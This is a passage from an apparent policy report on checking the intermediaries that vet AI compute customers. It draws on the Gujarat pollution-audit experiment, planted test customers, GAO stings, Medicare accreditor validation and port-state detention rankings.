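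Audit prices were also too low for many auditors to have taken all the readings they submitted. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or roughly $800. Plants in the old system said they paid 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said that 10,000 to 15,000 would buy a report.

### The new system

The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system for the audit years 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed in the old one.

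In the new system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a small profit. A plant could no longer replace a strict auditor with a lenient one or make the fee depend on the readings.

Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, in visits called backchecks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same spots. Auditors knew the 20% figure but not which plants the colleges would visit. The colleges had plenty of experience auditing larger polluters, but they never audited plants of the kind in the study.

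In the first year, the researchers set no penalty for inaccurate readings, though auditors may have worried about losing future work. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they calculated the gap between the auditor's readings and the backchecks, scaled it by how much readings for that pollutant normally vary, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

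The researchers also needed true readings from plants in the old system. Near the end of the second year, they sent the colleges to some of those plants, again unannounced and with no effect on anyone's pay. They gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked in the new system, so the results may not be typical of all plants in the old system.

### What the backchecks found

The paper's estimates for all pollutants together imply these shares of readings within the legal limit:

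| | According to auditors | According to backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. These are net figures, because a reading wrongly reported as over the limit cancels out one wrongly reported as under it.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself to check whether the new system had simply attracted better auditors. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the new system. A stricter comparison, which also subtracts the backcheck readings, found a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and the difference could be due to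 chance (p = 0.12). The board had certified all of these firms, so certification alone hadn't made them honest.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network the economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of it was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped.

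The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution and often stayed over the limit. This fits how the board punished violations. Readings more than ten times the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnected utility over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, describes how the same project also tested extra government inspections. These raised the average from 1.4 to 3.1 inspections per plant a year and more than doubled the number of citations. But costly sanctions did not increase significantly, and a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. More checking of compute customers could fail in the same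 way if the government rarely acts on the results.

### Readings just below the limit

The false reports tended to put emissions just below the limit. For suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot from a boiler stack, the limit is 150 milligrams per cubic meter. In the old system, auditors reported readings between 75% and 100% of that limit at 73% of plants. The backchecks found readings in that range at only 19% of plants. They also found 59% of plants over the limit, whereas the auditors had reported 7%.

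Statisticians call such a pile-up bunching. An auditor who makes up a number will want one that passes without attracting attention, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that a figure just under the limit is less conspicuous than a very low one. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Those plants had no violations to hide, so their auditors had probably written down a standard figure to avoid the cost of measuring, which makes these false readings look like laxity rather than corruption.

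Bunching doesn't prove that anyone lied. Plants might run their filters just enough to pass, or the government might have set the limit at a level most plants could barely meet. Only the backchecks ruled out these explanations. But before paying for any backchecks, the board could have seen the bunching in the reports it already had and used it to decide where to look.

If the auditors had sent only "pass" or "fail", the board would have seen that 93% of plants passed on particulate matter, but could not have told whether that many plants were clean. Similarly, a regulator who receives a "yes" for 99% of compute customers can't tell from those answers alone whether they are true.

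In an earlier draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) found that auditors misreported most often on the pollutants most likely to bring a penalty. A regulator can look for that pattern only if it gets a separate result for each rule, rather than one combined answer.

### What an intermediary could report besides yes or no

Vetting compute customers also produces numbers that can be checked for bunching near a limit. Suppose a rule bars any customer that sanctioned parties own at least half of. The intermediary could report how many approved customers fall into each band of sanctioned ownership, such as 30% to 40% and 40% to 50%. A large group just under 50% might mean that the intermediary is understating sanctioned ownership or that customers are rearranging their shares to pass. Either would be a good reason to inspect some customer files. If customers that order more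 than a set amount of computing power face closer checks, the intermediary could also group them by the amount they order. Bunching just below the set amount might mean that large customers are splitting their orders.

In other fields, the intermediary could record how long each check took, which registries it consulted, how many layers of owners it traced, and whether an employee cleared a name that the screening software had flagged. The regulator could then spot a suspicious pattern, such as one employee approving 400 customers in an afternoon, without seeing the customers' names.

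The regulator could also ask what the intermediary charges and how many people it employs. If a proper check costs $200, as in the earlier example, an intermediary that sells one for $50 is probably skipping some of the work, much like Gujarat's cheap auditors. Comparing prices wouldn't work for a cloud provider that vets its own customers for free, but the provider could still report its staff hours.

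Leaving out names doesn't guarantee anonymity. Very few companies rent tens of thousands of advanced chips, so a row showing that much usage could identify one of them. The intermediary could report only the number of customers in each band, and merge bands that contain very few. But the bands near a threshold have to stay fairly narrow. In Gujarat the bunching was in the top quarter of the permitted range, and a single band for everything under the limit would have shown only that the readings passed.

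The argument for richer reports is an inference from the Gujarat data, since the experiment didn't compare numerical reports with pass-or-fail ones. Gujarat's auditors also had little reason to disguise false figures when nobody was checking them. An intermediary that knows the regulator searches for bunching can spread its false figures more evenly. But it then has to invent more details, and an inspector who opens the file can check each one. A claim that someone consulted a particular registry on May 3 is much easier to disprove than a "yes". These methods would do little to catch an intermediary that sold five passes among 10,000 customers, because five files are too few to show up in any distribution.

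### How far the result carries over

The biggest problem in applying the experiment is that it tested several changes together. Every auditor in the new system was randomly assigned, received a fixed fee and faced possible backchecks, and in the second year all of them could also earn the bonus. Duflo and colleagues say that the sample was too small to test each part separately, and that the parts probably need each other. If backchecks were the only change, an auditor who wanted the plant's business next year would still gain from being lenient, and an auditor who was only paid more could keep the extra money without auditing any better.

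There are some hints about the separate effects. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system just as the bonus began, but not in the old system. However, the bonus started for everyone in the new system at once, so something else could have caused the jump. The paper also has tentative evidence that auditors who had recently been backchecked became more accurate at their old-system plants, where the plant still paid their fee, which suggests backchecks have some effect of their own. Still, a government that adopted backchecks but let customers choose and pay their intermediary should not expect an 80% drop in false passes.

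The regulator would also have to decide how many backchecks to pay for. A 20% rate would mean repeating 2,000 checks for 10,000 customers, far more than the 300 files in the earlier examples. Duflo and colleagues put the cost at $180 per plant a year. They advise against saving money by checking less often and punishing harder, as simple deterrence arithmetic would suggest, partly because the law limits the penalties. They also argue that rarer backchecks are easier to corrupt, since there are fewer backcheckers to bribe and each reading counts for more.

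A college can backcheck a pollution audit by putting its own instrument in the same stack ten days later and taking a reading independent of the audit firm. A second examiner can likewise repeat the factual parts of vetting a compute customer, such as whether the company exists, who owns it, who pays its bills and how much compute it uses, but nobody can measure what the customer intends to do with a model. The factual checks are in one way easier than measuring pollution, because ownership usually changes less from week to week than smoke does. But the backcheckers took new readings at the plant instead of rereading the auditor's notes. The equivalent for a compute customer is re-performance, in which another examiner repeats the vetting and so sees the customer's data.

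Even then, two examiners who rely on the same false ownership record will agree and both be wrong. But a regulator can invent a suspicious customer, without harming anybody, and see whether the examiners report it. This applies David Rahman's model, in which the regulator secretly creates the violation that the monitor should report. Duflo and colleagues note that in Gujarat this would have meant encouraging plants to pollute more, which they thought might be impractical.

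### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved three of the changes in 2012: random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic experts. The High Court had created the audit system, so it also had to agree, and the reform took effect only in January 2015. J-PAL reports that software now assigns auditors across the state, leaving no discretion to the auditors or the regulator.

The backchecks fared worse. A news item from the time, Harvard's *Pilot project prompts pollution control reforms in Indian State*, said that the new guidelines required a second check of auditors' work. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a follow-up by the organization that funded the experiment, found that on-site rechecks had still not begun and that board officials were reading through the audit reports instead. A former official said that the board had taken up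 only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. Nobody gave 3ie a reason, but it suspected a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

Gujarat kept the parts of the scheme that could run on software and a fee schedule, but postponed the part that required people to visit plants. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports a new comparison of audits with independent measurements since 2015, so it is unclear whether the statewide system is as accurate as the experimental one. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on versions of the scheme, but 3ie found that neither had changed its rules by 2019.

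India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors and leave fees to later guidelines. An auditor's listed tasks also include audits assigned by a project's owner, which seems hard to reconcile with random assignment. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't include repeating their measurements. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a legal commentary, argues that gaps in authority and transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility. The government gave the agency's role to the National Productivity Council in March 2026, and the council's page *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* says application forms for auditors will be available soon.

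## Covert tests with planted customers

File samples and repeat checks both expose real customers' records. Planted customers don't, and the regulator already knows the right answer for each one.

### How a test works

The regulator needs applicants who clearly should be refused. One might be a trading company whose papers name a harmless owner, while its address, phone number and payments lead to a company on the sanctions list. A proper check must be able to find the fault. If the forgery were perfect, even a careful intermediary would accept the company, and the regulator couldn't tell careful intermediaries from lax ones. To prevent this, the regulator can show each application to a few trusted examiners and use only the applications in which they find the fault. It also needs some applicants who should be accepted, since an intermediary that refused everyone would otherwise get a perfect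 score.

The regulator then submits the applications through the ordinary channels, without warning and spread over several months, and compares the answers with the right ones. The share of bad planted customers that the intermediary refuses is an estimate of Se in the formula from Lewis and Torgerson, and the share of good ones it passes is an estimate of Sp. The regulator already knows R, the share of all customers refused, so it can solve for the share that ought to be refused:

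π = (R + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose an intermediary refuses 1% of its customers, and tests show that it refuses half of the bad ones and passes 99.5% of the good ones. Then π is 0.005 / 0.495, or about 1%, so about 100 customers in 10,000 are bad and about 50 of them get through. This estimate of π is very sensitive to small errors in Sp. If Sp were 99% instead of 99.5%, the formula would give zero bad customers, and it would take thousands of good planted customers to tell those two figures apart. The estimate of Se is much more useful.

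Sending 20 bad planted customers to each of the four intermediaries in the earlier table would distinguish most of them, although all four reported 99% "yes" answers. The careful intermediary would refuse all 20, the one that errs in both directions would refuse about 10, and the one that refuses harmless customers for show would refuse none. But the intermediary that sold five passes would also refuse all 20, because none of them had paid.

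The regulator has to repeat the test every year or so because staff and software change. It needs new identities each time, since an intermediary may remember the old ones or share them with others.

### Paying a monitor to find staged violations

Tests can also give an intermediary a reason to do its checks. Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposed a contract for a monitor whose work takes effort and whose findings nobody else can see. Rahman's 2010 draft introduces the idea with a restaurant owner, Ann, who hires Bob to count the till every night and tell her if it doesn't match the bills. If Ann pays a bonus for each mismatch, Bob will report one without counting. If she pays him the same whatever he reports, he has no reason to lie, but also no reason to count.

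Ann sometimes secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights she pays him only if he doesn't. Bob can't tell which answer will earn his wage unless he counts.

Suppose that a check costs an intermediary $200 and always reveals the truth. To keep the first version simple, the regulator has planted every applicant, nine good ones for each bad one. It pays A for a correct "yes", B for a correct "no" and nothing for a wrong answer. The intermediary's average earnings per applicant are:

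| What the intermediary does | Average earnings |
|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | 0.9A + 0.1B − $200 |
| Always says yes without checking | 0.9A |
| Always says no without checking | 0.1B |

Checking pays better than always saying yes if B is more than $2,000, and better than always saying no if A is more than about $222. In general, if a check costs c and a share μ of applicants are good, A must exceed c/μ and B must exceed c/(1 − μ). When c is 1, these thresholds are the payments in Rahman's example.

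The regulator can pay only for answers about planted customers, because it doesn't know the right answers for real applicants. If every 1,000 applications include 10 good planted customers and 10 bad ones, A and B must each exceed $20,000 to make checking all 1,000 worthwhile. A fine of the same size for each wrong answer would work equally well. The payment for a correct "yes" probably matters less in practice, since an intermediary that refused everyone would soon have no business.

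The example assumes that the intermediary cares only about its average earnings, can't tell planted customers from real ones, and trusts the regulator to pay. It also assumes that the payments can be as large as necessary. If the law capped the fine at $100,000, the regulator would need at least two bad planted customers in every 1,000 applications.

Staged violations also give an intermediary a reason to keep looking, which inspections alone can't do. If every customer were honest, the intermediary would never find anything and would stop looking. Planted customers ensure there is always something to find. Rahman notes that real organizations already do this. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of bombs onto airport X-ray screens, and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, slips in images whose quality is already known.

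The main weakness is collusion. In Rahman's example, a worker who has secret instructions to shirk can tell the monitor, who then knows what to report without looking. Similarly, an official could sell the list of planted compute customers. *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains* (Strulovici, 2021) models a chain of self-interested guardians who watch one another, where any two neighbors can make a corrupt deal. In this model, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments have no upper limit. A regulator can limit access to its list to two or three people, but it still has to trust them.

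### Shell companies

Corporate service providers, the firms that set up shell companies for customers, have a job quite like the intermediary's. A shell company has no real business but can hold bank accounts and property, so criminals use it to hide what they own. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the international standard-setter on money laundering, requires countries to ensure that authorities can find a company's real owner. In practice, this depends on the provider identifying its customer.

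In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether company formation providers check their customers' identity. They posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each email asked about setting up a company, and most asked which identity documents the provider would need.

The researchers assigned different versions of the email at random. In the low-risk version, the consultant came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Denmark or New Zealand. In the corruption version, he came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea, worked in government procurement and wanted secrecy. In the terrorism version, he was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia. Another version offered the provider extra money for confidentiality.

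Overall, 48% of the replies didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a photo document, and 22% didn't ask for any. These are the results by profile outside the separate US sample, as shares of all emails sent:

| Customer profile | Offered a company without ID | Asked for certified ID | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 8.7% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 15.2% | 53.6% |
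| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 15.3% | 58.1% |
| Offer of extra money | 6.0% | 14.2% | 49.9% |

The remaining providers refused or asked for weaker identification. The corrupt-looking consultant was just as likely as the harmless one to get an offer without ID. Findley and colleagues also stress that fewer providers asked him for certified ID, but most of that difference arose because fewer replied to him. Among providers that replied, about a third asked for certified ID in both versions. So they were about equally careful with both customers, although the rules required them to be stricter with the risky one. They were more wary of the terrorism profile, but 23 of 425 emails still brought an offer without ID.

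Most of the providers' silence probably had nothing to do with risk. To test whether providers that had never answered were politely refusing, the researchers sent them a harmless message asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that too.

Of the US providers that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. But when the email mentioned that the Internal Revenue Service enforces disclosure rules, offers without ID fell from 11.1% to 7.6% of all emails. Mentioning the FATF's rules made no clear difference, which suggests that providers respond to an enforcer when they expect it to contact them.

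A customer would have to approach about 25 providers in tax havens to get one offer without ID, compared with 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. Findley and colleagues add that several countries that regulate providers had near-perfect records. This is encouraging for a system of accredited intermediaries, though those countries may differ in other ways too.

The study recorded which documents providers asked for, but not whether they would have noticed a fake. A lax provider can ask for a passport and file whatever it receives without checking it. A test of compute intermediaries would have to continue until the intermediary accepts or rejects the planted customer.

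A second round in 2020–21 added about 5,400 inquiries. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) report in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* that offers without ID rose from 8.7% to 10% of all approaches and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. The two rounds used different lists of providers, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real. Still, a decade of new ownership rules had produced no visible improvement, which regulators would have had trouble learning from the rules themselves.

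In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) then tested the world's internationally connected banks, using real shell companies they had formed. The banks treated high-risk and low-risk companies almost alike, and the amount of money on offer made little difference. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines. If compute intermediaries do the same, many of their false passes will come from lax checking, which planted customers are good at exposing.

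### What a clean record proves

Suppose an intermediary refuses all 60 bad customers that a regulator plants. Let f be its failure rate, the share of such customers it would pass in the long run. The chance of 60 correct refusals in a row is (1 − f)^60. This chance is 5% when f is about 4.9%, so the regulator can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 5%. For n tests without a failure, the limit is

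1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Bad planted customers, all refused | Highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If even one of the 60 gets through, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

In eight countries in *Global Shell Games*, including Denmark, Jersey and the Cayman Islands, no provider offered to set up a company without ID. The study ranked only countries with at least 25 approaches, but finding no failures in 25 approaches is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 11%. The average failure rate in the international sample was 8.4%, and a country with that rate would have an 11% chance of showing no failures in 25 approaches.

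Sixty tests may still give a regulator more information than 300 randomly chosen files. In the earlier example, only one customer in 100 is bad, so most of the files don't show how the intermediary treats bad customers, whereas every bad planted customer does. If 100 bad customers apply, a failure rate below 4.9% means fewer than about five false passes, while a clean sample of 300 files would leave up to about 100 possible. This comparison assumes that the intermediary treats planted customers like real bad ones, which favors the planted tests.

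The 60 planted customers also need to have different faults. An intermediary with good screening software might catch 60 names on the sanctions list but miss every hidden owner. If the regulator uses six kinds of fault, with ten customers for each, an intermediary that catches all 60 could still have a failure rate of up to 26% for any one kind.

Finding a very lax intermediary takes far fewer tests. One that approves everyone fails the first test, and one that catches half of bad customers has a 3% chance of refusing five planted customers in a row.

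### Government investigators as applicants

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, regularly sends in fictitious applicants. It submitted 20 fake products to Energy Star, the government's label for energy-efficient products. The program approved 15, rejected two and didn't answer on the other three, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phony products get U.S. energy-efficiency label*. One of the approved products was an electric heater with a feather duster and strips of flypaper attached, which GAO had described as a room air cleaner. The label was in effect an attestation without data, because nobody was verifying the energy savings that manufacturers reported.

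GAO has also tested the federal marketplace for subsidized health insurance. Bagdoyan (2025), in *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act*, told Congress that GAO had applied for coverage for four fictitious people in October 2024 and that all four got it. Their subsidies totaled about $2,350 a month. For 2025, GAO used 20 fictitious applicants, and the marketplace approved 19. GAO dropped the other application after a broker stopped responding. In September 2025, 18 of the 20 still had coverage, at a cost of more than $10,000 a month.

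Two of the 2024 applicants went through private brokers. Insurers pay these brokers for enrolling people, so the brokers have a conflict of interest similar to that of an intermediary paid by its customers. The brokers' systems flagged the applicants' Social Security numbers as unverified, but both brokers called the marketplace and got the applications through. The marketplace later notified one of these applicants that it had verified their income from the documents they had sent. GAO knew that nobody had done this check, because it had never sent any income documents, but an inspector reading the notice would have assumed that someone had.

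Bagdoyan warned that the results don't generalize to all enrollees. Planted applicants can reveal a weakness but not how often real people exploit it. To look for actual misuse, GAO had to analyze enrollment records. It found more than 29,000 Social Security numbers that were each used for over a year's worth of subsidized coverage within 2023, which could reflect fraud or data entry errors. A regulator of compute intermediaries would face the same limit if it never looked at real files.

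The 2024 and 2025 results were similar to those of GAO's tests from 2014 to 2016, so a failed test doesn't necessarily lead to a repair. Even a repair may not last or cover other weak points. After GAO obtained a license to buy radioactive material in 2007, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said, "We've fixed the problem," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dirty-bomb material bought in GAO sting*. In a later test, regulators stopped two of GAO's three fictitious companies but licensed the third. In 2022 GAO tested sellers instead of regulators, and the NRC acknowledged that two of GAO's three orders had gone through.

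### Friends, suspicion and cost

To catch an intermediary that sells passes only to friends, the regulator could have its planted customers offer bribes. But a corrupt intermediary has good reason to distrust a stranger with cash, and *Global Shell Games* gives little reason to expect much from this approach. Its summary says that requests for certified ID fell "precipitously" when the consultant offered extra money, but they fell only from 18.9% to 14.2%, and offers without any ID didn't rise.

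Police forces have dealt with this by using people whom corrupt officers already trust. Rahman describes honest officers who joined corrupt groups as informants, and corrupt officers who tested their colleagues in return for leniency. Similarly, a regulator that caught a customer that had bought a pass could offer it a lighter penalty for going back and asking for another. The regulator could also plant a customer that rents small amounts honestly for two years before asking for a favor. Both methods would be slow, and the regulator could run only a few of these tests. But a few may be enough to make an intermediary doubt whether the customers it trusts are working for the regulator.

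Intermediaries may also recognize tests. One that would normally pass half of bad customers, but recognizes and refuses half of the planted ones, will seem to pass only 25%. Findley and colleagues waited at least three months between approaches to the same provider, and put small language errors in some emails to make them more believable. Some providers still suspected a scam. Suspicion can be useful, because an intermediary that treats every odd applicant as a possible test will check them all properly. But it may still pass a bad customer it knows is not a test, perhaps because they have done business for ten years.

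It costs money to make a planted customer convincing. An email from an invented consultant is almost free, but the researchers incorporated a dozen companies for *Banking bad?*, according to the study's replication data, and GAO leased premises for the three companies that sought radioactive-materials licenses. A planted customer ordering thousands of advanced chips would also need funding, staff and a history that people in the industry can confirm, so the method is better suited to small and medium orders. Only a few companies place the largest orders, so the regulator could inspect the files on those orders directly.

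Most tests would also end when the intermediary answers. To find out whether it notices suspicious use later, the regulator would have to pay for a planted customer to rent computing power and use it suspiciously.

The regulator would need legal authority for these tests. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley and colleagues asked for offers but never bought a company, because signing legal documents in false names would have been a crime. A government could exempt its testers from its own laws, but not from those of another country where they register a company. It would also have to warn the police discreetly, since a good intermediary may report a planted customer, as a few providers threatened to do with the study's invented consultants.

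The regulator could make covert tests a condition of accreditation, so that intermediaries agree to them without knowing when they will happen. It would also have to keep information that identifies the firms it tested, because it would need that evidence to withdraw an accreditation. Findley and colleagues destroyed this information so that nobody could punish a provider for its answers.

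## Repeat inspections: what governments find when they redo a certifier's work

To learn how many real customers a certifier wrongly passes, a government has to recheck some of them. The United States did this with hospitals and other health facilities for decades. European port inspectors do something similar with ships, but they examine the ship and don't review the certifier's files.

### How accreditation replaces a Medicare inspection

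Medicare, the US public health insurance program mainly for older people, pays only facilities that meet federal health and safety conditions. A facility can have state inspectors check this on behalf of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the program, or it can pay a private accreditor that CMS has approved. If the accreditor finds that the facility meets the conditions, CMS "deems" it to comply, and state inspectors stop their routine visits. In fiscal year 2021, 82% of hospitals used accreditation for this purpose, according to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025).

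Hospitals choose and pay their accreditors, much as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. CMS (2026) notes in a fact sheet that some accreditors also sell consulting services to the same hospitals, often just before the accreditation visit, and that some tell hospitals the date in advance, which violates CMS policy. CMS has also seen rather little of the accreditors' work. Accreditors enter dates, findings and the severity of problems into a database, but CMS has not consistently required them to send the inspection reports.

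To check the accreditors, CMS used to send state inspectors to a sample of facilities within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. The inspectors did a full inspection without knowing what the accreditor had found. In 2019 they visited 315 facilities, including 99 of the 3,332 accredited general hospitals.

CMS then compared the two sets of findings for serious faults, meaning those that substantially limit a facility's ability to give adequate care or that harm patients' health and safety. If the state inspectors found a serious fault and the accreditor had reported nothing comparable, CMS counted the fault as missed. The disparity rate is the number of facilities with at least one missed serious fault, divided by the number inspected twice. If accreditors missed serious faults at 12 of 77 facilities, the rate would be 16%.

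These are the latest results:

| Facility type | Inspected twice, 2019 | State found a serious fault | Accreditor missed at least one | Disparity rate, 2019 | Disparity rate, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospitals | 99 | 48 | 42 | 42% | 45% |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 20 | 12 | 9 | 45% | 100% |
| Critical access (small rural) hospitals | 13 | 7 | 6 | 46% | 42% |
| Outpatient surgery centers | 67 | 26 | 23 | 34% | 18% |
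| Hospices | 32 | 6 | 6 | 19% | 20% |
| Home health agencies | 84 | 8 | 7 | 8% | 12% |

CMS suspended the repeat inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, so the 2020 rates cover only five months. The 100% rate for psychiatric hospitals comes from five visits.

Where state inspectors found serious faults, accreditors had missed at least one at 7 of 8 home health agencies and 42 of 48 general hospitals, which is 88% in both cases. Accreditors seem to do much better with home health agencies than with hospitals mostly because state inspectors found few serious faults at the agencies. Home health agencies treat patients at home, so they have no building that could fail a fire inspection.

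The disparity rate therefore depends on how common faults are as well as how often accreditors miss them. It also falls if state inspectors are careless and find fewer faults. A regulator comparing two compute intermediaries should divide each one's false passes by the number of bad customers the regulator's examiners find, including those the intermediary refused, rather than by the number of files they reopen. Otherwise an intermediary with mostly honest customers will look careful even if its checks are poor.

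### When two inspectors disagree

An accreditor with a bad score can object that the hospital changed between the two visits. A head nurse may have left, or someone may have blocked a fire exit. CMS acknowledges that the 60-day gap can make the comparison less accurate. It assumes that a serious fault found on the second visit was already there on the first, but under the regulation, a fault counts as missed only where that conclusion is reasonable.

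The premise that these faults already existed when the certifier inspected is more convincing for buildings than for patient care, because a hospital's fire walls are unlikely to change in two months. Building faults, mostly breaches of the fire code, have consistently contributed most to the disparity rate at the types of facility that must meet the code. The most commonly missed faults involved fire and smoke barriers, followed by sprinklers.

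Inspectors also differ on whether a fault is bad enough to count as serious. CMS partly allows for this by giving the accreditor credit if it reported the same fault as minor, but it gives no partial credit for finding only some of a facility's serious faults. The Joint Commission, the largest hospital accreditor, got its 100% disparity rate for psychiatric hospitals even though it had reported some of the same faults as the state at each of the five hospitals.

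This rule makes a big difference where facilities have several faults. An accreditor that catches 80% of serious faults will miss at least one about half the time at a facility with three (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). In 2020, the Joint Commission missed something at 10 of the 11 general hospitals where state inspectors found serious faults. State inspectors cited the building requirements 18 times at its hospitals, and the Joint Commission had missed nine of those. Missing half is still poor, but it is a fairer measure of the accreditor's work than the share of hospitals where it missed something.

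State inspectors can also be wrong. If they report a serious fault where there is none, the accreditor gets the blame for missing it. A regulator could estimate this error by sending two government teams separately to the same hospitals. If the two teams differ at 15% of hospitals, a disparity rate of 15% is no evidence against an accreditor.

Counting disagreements in both directions would also help. The disparity rate includes only faults that the state found and the accreditor missed. Two equally careful inspectors should each find about the same number of faults that the other missed. If nearly all the extra findings come from the state, the accreditor is either less thorough or more lenient.

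A regulator that repeats an intermediary's checks on compute customers will face the same objections. Changes over time should be easier to handle, because many company registries keep dated records, and an examiner can look up who owned a customer on the day the intermediary approved it. Differences of judgment will be harder, because two honest examiners may disagree about whether a chain of four holding companies is suspicious or just good tax planning. The regulator could ask both to record the facts separately from their conclusions, and treat a wrong fact as much stronger evidence of laxity than a different conclusion.

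### Watching the accreditor at work

CMS has also tried to answer these objections by sending officials along on the accreditor's own visit, so that both see the same hospital on the same day. It did this on 30 visits in 2018 and 2019, and resumed the trial in fiscal year 2024.

CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the final version of a rule proposed in 2024, describes problems that officials saw but a second inspection would not have revealed. Some accreditors kept to a strict timetable even when they found something that needed investigating. Some worked through yes-or-no checklists, or may have accepted a facility's word without looking at documents. Separately, CMS reviewed 22 applications from accreditors for approval and found that in nine cases the accreditor had not examined enough records.

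In 2024, CMS proposed using both repeat inspections and observed visits. Commenters generally liked the observed visits, which they considered more accurate and less burdensome for hospitals. The final rule, which takes effect in June 2027, keeps only the observed visits. It replaces the old disparity rate with a "process disparity rate", the share of Medicare's conditions that the accreditor should have examined during the visit but didn't. An accreditor that examines 75 of the 100 conditions it should have examined gets a rate of 25%.

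CMS will set a threshold for acceptable performance. An accreditor that fails to meet it will have ten business days to submit an improvement plan, which CMS will publish after approving it. Until now, CMS has handled poor results through conversations and letters, without requiring a specific plan. That may help explain why, as CMS reported in 2025, disparity rates had been above an acceptable level for most types of facility since 2000.

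The new measure has a serious weakness because it shows only whether the accreditor looked at each requirement, not whether it noticed what was wrong. In the trial, the average process disparity rate for hospitals was 10%, based on 11 visits, while the repeat inspections of 2019 gave a disparity rate of 42%. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them is not an error rate. But an accreditor can examine every requirement and still miss serious faults. In a CMS illustration using 2018 data, observers had no concerns about how accreditors worked on six requirements, including emergency services and medical staff, but the accreditors' findings on those requirements fell short.

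People are also likely to work more carefully when an official is watching. CMS proposed that the observed visits be unannounced, but the accreditor will know the official is there as soon as the visit starts. Observation is therefore good for finding bad training and methods, but not for finding out how carefully an accreditor works when unobserved. A corrupt accreditor would follow the rules for the day. By giving up repeat inspections, CMS loses its most direct measure of what accreditors miss. It will still have inspections prompted by complaints, of which there were 3,778 in fiscal year 2021, but complaints don't come from a random sample of hospitals.

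For compute customers, an official could similarly sit beside the intermediary's analyst for a day. The official would see real customers' records and might learn that the analyst never checks the company registry. But a regulator that relied on this alone would not know how many customers the intermediary wrongly passes.

### Ranking ship certifiers by detentions

Every merchant ship sails under the flag of a country, which is responsible for certifying that the ship is safe. Many countries leave this work to private certifiers, known as recognized organizations, such as Lloyd's Register and DNV. When one of their ships reaches a foreign port, the authorities there have a certificate from a private body they did not choose.

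Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU), 26 European countries and Canada inspect foreign ships in their ports. If an inspector finds dangerous faults, the port can detain the ship until the owner fixes them. In 2025, 688 of 16,474 inspections (4.18%) led to detention, according to the Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Most faults are not the certifier's responsibility. For example, a crew may have let a lifeboat engine seize up long after the last survey. The inspectors therefore attribute a detention to the certifier only if the certifier was responsible for at least one of the faults that led to it. In 2025, this happened on average in 0.43% of inspections of ships that a certifier had covered, or about one in 230.

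The Paris MoU adds up each certifier's inspections and attributed detentions over three years and tests whether the total is too high to be bad luck. The limit is

u = N × p + 0.5 + z × √(N × p × (1 − p))

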